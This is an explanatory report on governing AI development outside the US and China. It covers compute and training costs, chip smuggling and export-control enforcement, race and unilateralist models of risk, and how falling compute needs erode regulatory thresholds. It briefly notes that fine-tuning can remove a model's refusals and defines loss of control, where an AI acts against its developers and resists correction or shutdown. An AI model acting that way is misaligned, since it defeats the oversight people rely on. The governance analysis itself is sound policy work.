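# Governing AI risks from smaller states, firms and non-state actors

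## Who develops advanced AI besides the United States and China, and what would a regime have to do?

Much of the debate about AI governance concerns the United States and China, whose companies train most of the strongest AI systems. But South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union are also funding their own models or data centres, private companies rent computing power across borders, and smugglers get restricted chips past customs. An agreement between the United States and China would leave many of them unbound.

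A regime is a set of rules and the institutions that monitor, verify and enforce them. What a regime for these other developers would have to do depends on what they can do, which depends on how people make AI models.

### What training takes

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training begins with random weights. The developer's software compares the model's prediction of each next word in a passage with the actual word, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the output is fluent and often correct. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and graded attempts at tasks. They mostly use this second phase to get a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse requests such as help with a weapon. The finished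 model is a file of numbers, even if it is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time.

The expensive ingredient is compute, the processing power that goes into training or running the model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a unit of account, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job. A thousand of them would need four months for this model, and ten thousand would need twelve days. The chips must also exchange results constantly while they work, which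 is why developers pack them into data centres with fast cabling, cooling and a large electricity supply. Once training ends, chips of the same kind answer the users' questions.

Smaller projects cost far less. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts systems from 10²³ FLOP upward, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A hundred H100s would reach that threshold in about a month under the assumptions above.

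The developer then decides who may have the file. Many keep it on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface, as with 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Others publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, and anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model Swahili or tax law, but it can also remove its refusals. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that companies cite this danger when they withhold weights. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot in practice recall the copies. A stolen file works just as well as a published one, so a thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the chips to run the model.

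### Where the compute and the models are

In early 2026, *Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), credited the United States and China with about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and gave a count of cutting-edge models for 2024. The capacity figure agrees with *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of the large AI machines its researchers could identify. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a newer estimate that follows chips through customs records and includes those China makes itself. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports a model count from South Korea's science ministry that is newer than Stanford HAI's from early 2026.

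| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI compute received since 2022, estimate of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Cutting-edge models, 2024 | 73 together with China | (see left) | 13 | ECFR |
| Notable models, 2025, count of February 2026 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |
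| Notable models, 2025, later count | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | Brookings |

The first two rows measure different things, so they don't show a decline from 90% to 82%. The Chinese share is the least reliable number in both. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad, but gives the figure as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The model counts can also change, because Epoch's curators keep adding models after the year has ended.

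Counting models also overstates the rest of the world's share of AI development, because a small model counts as much as a huge one. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* weights the models in Epoch's database by the computation used to train them, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Many countries could not train an advanced model at home. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* reports an Oxford University analysis that found 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI, and 24 with the kind of compute needed to train an advanced model.

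A chip's location, however, is a poor guide to who is using it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, compute policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that someone can log in to an AI chip from another continent, whereas a missile's owner has to physically keep it somewhere.

### Firms, smaller states and clandestine groups

Firms build nearly all advanced AI. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and universities alone produced one. Epoch AI credits five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) with 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But firms can train models on chips they don't own, as most frontier developers do, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud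 partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up, shows how far a smaller company outside the great powers can get. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reported that, according to the science ministry, this made it tenth in the world and the best model from any country other than the United States and China. Naver Cloud, a much better-known Korean company, fine-tuned foreign models instead, which is cheaper. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reported that the ministry dropped it from a state-backed contest for doing so, because the contest required training from scratch. Fine-tuning is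 common outside such contests, and it poses a problem for regulators because a company that only fine-tunes buys few chips and so attracts little notice.

Smaller states mostly act through firms, which they supply with money, land, electricity and orders. The most important of these states are the middle powers, which have significant economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own.

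South Korea has gone furthest. In June 2025 it began a contest to develop models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By October 2026 officials had concluded that a competition for modest numbers of chips would not close the gap, and they announced a second project. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in equity, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data, and private investors are to match the sum (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The project's stated rivals are the leading Chinese open models. It is due to start in March 2027 (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

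Japan has chosen to focus more narrowly on models for robots and industrial machinery. Its Noetra initiative is developing them with investment from 44 companies and organisations, and Brookings expects the initiative's cluster to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips.

Switzerland's project is smaller and more open than either. Two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its training data and code are available along with its weights (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus*). *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that users downloaded it more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. A successor is being trained on thousands of chips in Lugano.

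None of this amounts to parity. According to Brookings, public and private sources together may raise 30 billion euros for the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The motive is often insurance against losing access to foreign AI. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for every user until the government lifted the controls. Imanol Schlag, who helps to lead the Apertus project, said the reason for a Swiss model was that access to foreign AI is uncertain, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites the June episode as the prominent example. Governments that share this concern will be slow to accept a regime under which they would stop building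 AI and rely on American or Chinese suppliers.

The third class is clandestine groups, which include criminal and terrorist organisations and looser networks. Training a frontier model is almost certainly beyond them, because chips are expensive (Seoul has budgeted nearly $3 billion for 10,000) and a working data centre is hard to hide. But they can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, rent chips under a false name, or try to steal weights. Tran estimates that open models lag closed ones by five to twelve months, so a downloaded model could still be fairly advanced.

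The best-documented clandestine operations so far deal in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Smuggling on this scale takes great logistical skill, but it isn't evidence of skill in machine learning, since the smugglers' business is supplying customers. It shows that people outside any government's control can already obtain the hardware that many proposed regimes depend on controlling.

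### Three kinds of harm

Accidents are harms that nobody intended. For example, an AI system with access to a power company's computers might shut down the wrong equipment. In the extreme case, called loss of control, a system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or turn it off. These risks come from whoever trains or runs the most capable systems, even if they mean well, so firms and state-backed projects are the main concern.

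Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign, so anyone with access to a capable model is a potential source. Chatham House, the London think tank, expects non-state groups to become more capable as tools get cheaper and require less expertise. It also thinks some countries could advertise the absence of safeguards. This is a forecast, but it has a precedent in the spyware trade, which a few countries came to dominate.

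The third kind is conflict between states. AI can strengthen one side's weapons or make the other fear falling behind, and AI infrastructure can become a target. Chatham House writes that Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf Arab states in early 2026, partly to complicate military operations and partly to damage those states' plans for an AI economy.

An event can belong to more than one kind. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which did not involve AI, began as an attack on Ukraine that investigators attributed to Russian proxies. It then spread out of control, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and hit Russian-linked systems too. The distinction is still useful for designing a regime, because safety testing of new models may prevent accidents but does little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded an old one.

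### From a rule to its enforcement

The American controls on AI chips show what a regime has to do, from writing rules to punishing those who break them. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. In writing the rules, the first step, officials had to decide which chips the rules covered, which destinations needed a licence, and who would answer for a resale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes adding a duty to notify the government about chips and includes draft wording.

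Monitoring means continually collecting information about what people do under the rule, and customs records are one source. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with smuggling on a $3 billion scale. The gap is a good lead, but it isn't enough to identify a shipment or a culprit, and customs services sometimes record the same goods differently.

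Verification checks a specific claim. If a Malaysian company declared that it had bought a thousand servers for its own data centre, an inspector would go there, count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. If half were missing, the declaration would be false, and the authorities would have a case that trade statistics could not provide.

Enforcement aims to deter breaches by punishing them. Prosecutors can charge the people involved, and regulators can fine the company or cut off its supply. Some prosecutions are already under way, and Epoch AI draws much of its evidence on diverted chips from public indictments. Yet CNAS judged in 2025 that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermined the controls, which suggests that prosecutions had not deterred enough of the trade.

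Better inspection would not have stopped ByteDance from using chips in Malaysia, because American rules generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing abroad, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. This gap is in the rules, so an inspector who counted every chip in the building would have found no violation.

### Why one instrument will not do

A state can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and answer to other governments if it cheats, but it can also decline to sign. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" that gain influence by delaying commitments and keeping ties with both the United States and China. To persuade such countries to join, a treaty has to offer them more than they get from waiting.

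A firm cannot join a treaty, but a government can license, audit or fine it, or close a market to it. These powers work abroad only if other governments cooperate or the firm needs something from the regulating country, such as chips or customers.

A clandestine group does not sign agreements or hold a licence, and police can pursue its members only once they have identified them. Until then, the practical way to reach the group is through the companies whose services it needs. This is the argument for a know-your-customer rule, which requires suppliers to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. ChinaTalk advocates such a scheme for cloud providers, mainly to find out how Chinese companies use American chips, but the same records could also expose a criminal renting computing power under a false name. They would not help against a group running a downloaded model on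 its own computers. The remaining option there is resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse of a capability that has already spread.

Some developers will fall into more than one of these classes. One option for South Korea's frontier project is a special-purpose company in which the government holds shares alongside the country's leading AI developers. The government would then part-own a company it had to license and fine, so other treaty members would have good reason to want their own inspectors.

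## Why would more competitors make AI development more dangerous?

If South Korea's project succeeds, the world will have one more frontier developer. Some economists and philosophers think each additional developer raises the chance of disaster, even if the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. If they are right, a regime should limit the number of developers as well as their behavior. But a limit would also concentrate power among fewer developers, which is dangerous too.

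### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance sets it, and every value between 0 and µ is equally likely.
- s is the team's safety level, which the team chooses. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
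- µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. At µ = 4, it can make up only a quarter of that gap.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. It also runs from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk once the winner is determined. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

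The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They all face the same decision, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cost is the extra risk ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

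s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. A team's gain from taking fewer precautions doesn't depend on n, but the expected harm to the team falls as n grows. This is because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − ∆, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The two options are worth the same when s = ∆/e, so that is the most safety the leader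 can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues plotted the risk of disaster for two and five teams. Their formulas give these values, with two teams before the slash and five after it:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% / 80% | 0% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Only their own | 67% / 83% | 56% / 72% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
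| Everybody's | 67% / 83% | 42% / 67% | 12% / 27% |

Halving the enmity between teams (e) lowers the risk in every case at µ = 1. This supports joint projects and other measures that make a rival's success easier to accept. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when cutting corners would be worthwhile. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on e and µ.

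Adding teams does not raise the risk if skill matters so much that every team would still take full precautions, or if no team minds who wins. It can even lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, as the right-hand column shows. Only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, but by then the risk is already down to about 5%, so this exception is little reassurance about the races that worry people most.

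Nobody knows the right value of µ for AI. A start-up that skipped all its safety tests would still not catch a company with a hundred times as many chips. But two leading companies might be only weeks apart, so skipping tests could determine which one finishes first.

### Later models of the race

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied two states whose chances rise smoothly with their performance. State i beats state j with probability

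exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches the earlier one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety then buys a larger chance of victory.

Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the danger when they learn that they are close. This strengthens the case for letting inspectors publish what they find. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to measure, but they point to the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all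 sides went on publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans and British had a much better idea of what a bomb would take, and the United States invested heavily.

They also considered a race in which the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. The risk was higher in this race because each state's caution did less to help it succeed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of competing labs, so it can show the effect of adding a third competitor, which a two-state model cannot. Each lab sets aside 5% of its compute for safety and divides the rest between research and serving customers. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab, so each bears only part of the danger it creates.

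| Racing labs | Compute spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The calculation also assumes that a new lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab also brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows past three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. Total risk still rose in every case that Gan computed, up to five labs.

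The number of labs may matter less than the reward for arriving early. When Gan removed that reward, the risk with three labs fell to 12%, compared with 53% for two labs that race. In this scenario, weakening the incentive to hurry reduces risk more than removing a competitor does.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote less of it to safety and more to speed. They also find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some conditions by entering the race, so the effect of a new competitor depends on who it is.

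Competitors sometimes hold back instead of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms, the leader can advance a certain distance beyond the level that safety research supports, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a race to the bottom is more likely when their technologies are more alike. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if the risk is high enough, firms would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot observe one another well, each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. More developers means more conduct to observe, which probably makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain.

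Most of this work is about close rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two-player model leaves out private actors and smaller states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* offers some reassurance about them. It finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. People may be less patient than that, since participants who were behind in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about governments, but companies face a similar temptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

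### When one mistake is enough

Having many actors can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good but can each take a step that affects everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

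Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose that N developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone released it, and that each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release is safe. One developer judges correctly with probability 1 − p. If their judgements are independent, all N judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is

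1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of mistakenly publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five developers and about 40% with fifty, even though no developer has become more careless. A single mistake is enough because nobody can recall published weights.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real judgements are rarely independent. If all fifty developers relied on the same safety test and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken release would be 1%. If they formed five groups of ten, each with its own test, it would be about 5%. But when a test shared by all fifty developers is wrong, they all make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't catch it.

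Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four developers each have a 1% chance of error and a fifth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one errs is about 33%, the same as for forty careful developers. A regime that found and restrained the reckless developer would reduce the risk more than one that turned away a dozen careful applicants.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, for instance by holding a vote, or demand stronger evidence before they act. In their worked example, an actor on its own should go ahead if it estimates any net benefit. One of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is more than 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and one of four only if its estimate is larger than a typical error. National law can require such deference within a country, but the problem remains between countries, because the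 country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. A treaty could require deference between countries, but if every signatory has to ratify it, a single mistaken refusal can stop it from coming into force.

The strongest evidence against the recommendation is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good that their peers would have voted down, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The record is also a limited guide to AI because few of history's mavericks could have caused a worldwide disaster by being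 wrong. It is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but it gives much less support to letting every developer decide alone whether to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Weakest links and best shots

Safety is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the level of a public good can depend on only the smallest contribution (a weakest-link rule) or only the largest (a best-shot rule), rather than on the sum of all contributions.

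Keeping a dangerous capability out of criminals' hands is a weakest-link good if several developers have equivalent models, because a thief can target the developer that guards its weights worst. Export controls are similar, since smugglers look for the laxest customs service. A reliable method for making AI systems do what their developers intend would be closer to a best-shot good, because one team's discovery could serve everyone if the team shared it. Frontier accidents fit neither category exactly, because in Gan's model every lab adds to the danger. A careful lab reduces the total but cannot offset the danger from a careless one.

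Adding developers tends to lower the lowest effort among them and raise the highest. If each developer's effort falls at random between 0 and 100, the lowest averages 33 and the highest 67 with two developers, compared with 17 and 83 with five. A larger field therefore makes theft more likely, since thieves can target the least protected developer, but it also raises the chance that somebody solves a hard safety problem.

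Incentives partly offset this. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods most severely, since each can wait for somebody else to succeed. They undersupply weakest-link goods less, because anyone who contributes less than the rest lowers his own benefit too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. But the pattern depends on participants valuing the good. A company that doesn't care who steals its model will guard it badly whatever the others do, so security needs a minimum standard that covers everyone. For safety research it may be enough to fund a few strong teams and publish their results, though developers still have to adopt them.

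### The case for more developers

People who oppose a limit on the number of developers can accept much of this and still object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will have great economic, military and political power.
2. A limit on the number of developers puts that power in fewer hands.
3. Rival developers restrain one another, by giving customers an alternative and by exposing each other's failures.
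4. So a limit removes a safeguard, and the harm from this may exceed the harm from racing.

Anyone who fears an AI race has reason to accept that winning it could bring great power. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be transformative, which is why the teams in their model take such risks to build it. The model treats a successful project as a good outcome that can harm only rival teams, through enmity between them. It leaves out the effects on everyone who would have to live under a company or government with unmatched AI. The model can therefore show that fewer teams make a disaster less likely, but not that fewer teams are better overall.

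How much a limit concentrates power depends on its form. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so power would be unevenly spread even without a limit. Licensing only a handful of companies would entrench them. A joint project with many governments on its board would concentrate the research but could spread control over it. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, describes the industry as highly innovative despite having few players, and warns that antimonopoly measures could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. This is a reasonable response to economic concerns about concentration, but it does not address the fear that a government could use the only advanced AI in existence for surveillance, or that a company could cut off access for a country that displeased it.

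Competitors may expose one another's safety failures, but there are limits to what they can find and will report. An engineer at one company has the skill to test another company's public model and a motive to announce that a safeguard fails. But she can't see inside its data centre, where some of the worst accidents could happen before a release. Companies might also keep quiet about a fault they all share, since publicity could bring regulation on everyone. Independent auditors could provide much of this scrutiny without training frontier models, so they wouldn't add to the race. But they can't replace a supplier. When Anthropic had to suspend two of its models in June 2026, a customer who depended on them needed a competitor.

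The objection is therefore strongest against having a single developer, because a second gives customers an alternative, while a fifth adds much less. But the danger also rises fastest when there are few developers. In Gan's scenario, the third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth adds 6. How many developers to allow depends heavily on how likely one thinks a disaster is to begin with. Someone who puts the chance at 1% gives up little safety by allowing another lab, while someone who puts it at 50% may give up a lot.

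## How quickly do advanced capabilities reach smaller developers?

The number of developers able to train powerful models will keep growing, even if a regime limits how many are allowed to. Training a program to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Both also help the largest developers, who can spend the savings on a stronger model.

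### Two effects of cheaper computation

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time, with two results. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same pair of effects for training data.

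Suppose that three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and that some dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement shrinks threefold a year, events run as follows:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the capability | Developers able to train it | What the largest budget is worth at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 2.1 | 10²⁵ | 2 | 10²⁷ |
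| 4.2 | 10²⁴ | 3 | 10²⁸ |

The smallest developer gets the capability after about four years, but by then the largest can train a model that would take a hundred times its budget to train today.

The performance effect makes a regime's first task easier, because new dangers will usually appear first at the few companies that spend the most. A government can look for them by testing those companies' models and monitoring the largest data centres. The access effect means this approach will work only for a limited time. It also weakens any pause the leaders agree among themselves, because every year more developers outside the agreement can carry on without the leaders.

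Smaller developers may be the first to build some dangerous tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI needed for its language model GPT-3. A specialised program for designing pathogens might need just as little compute.

The table also holds budgets constant, whereas the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010. Leading developers also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends widen the lead, though a ceiling on useful performance would narrow it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved their performance very little since then.

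### How fast do the requirements fall?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon get nearly everything right on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model of capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, gets

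score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. With enough overlapping results, the formula can compare models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

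e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, for which estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, gives a higher estimate. A researcher took several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and several rested on only two or three models. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80%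 chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to do well on the tests. One also suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which used compute inefficiently, made later models look too efficient by comparison. Removing those two lowered the average to 44-fold per year and left the median at 16-fold.

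MIRI's figure should be higher than Ho and colleagues' because it measures how fast followers match capabilities that already exist. Followers know these capabilities are possible and can train on the leader's outputs, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have been made that way. The speed of followers is more relevant to governing smaller developers, although the estimate of it is rougher.

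Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these figures with an older estimate of threefold a year, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of training. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also gives two reasons to doubt that every developer gets the average gain. First, some inventions help more at larger scale. In one comparison, a newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this continues at the scale of modern models, a leader gains more than a start-up from the same idea. Second, much of the progress may come from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions.

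Chips are also getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the operations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. If that trend has continued, a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to match a model means a 4.2-fold fall in price, and a sixfold fall means 8.5-fold. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At those rates, the cost of matching it would drop below $1 million after 3.2 or 2.2 years. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a 3.2-fold fall a year, slower than either rate.

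### What happens to a compute threshold?

Many proposed rules apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and legislators are worried about a capability that needs 10²⁶ today. If the requirement shrinks by a factor r each year, it reaches the threshold after

t = ln(10²⁶ / 10²⁵) / ln r

years. The estimates above give:

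| Annual fall in compute needed | Years until the capability needs only 10²⁵ FLOP | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | low end for both Epoch AI and MIRI |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | older estimate, 2012 to 2023 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | Ho and colleagues |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | Epoch AI author's best guess |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | MIRI researcher's expectation |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | high end for Epoch AI |

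Once the compute needed to train a capability falls below the threshold, a developer can train it without any obligation to the government. More people can also get the hardware they need. A thousand H100s would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than ten months for 10²⁵ and a month for 10²⁴.

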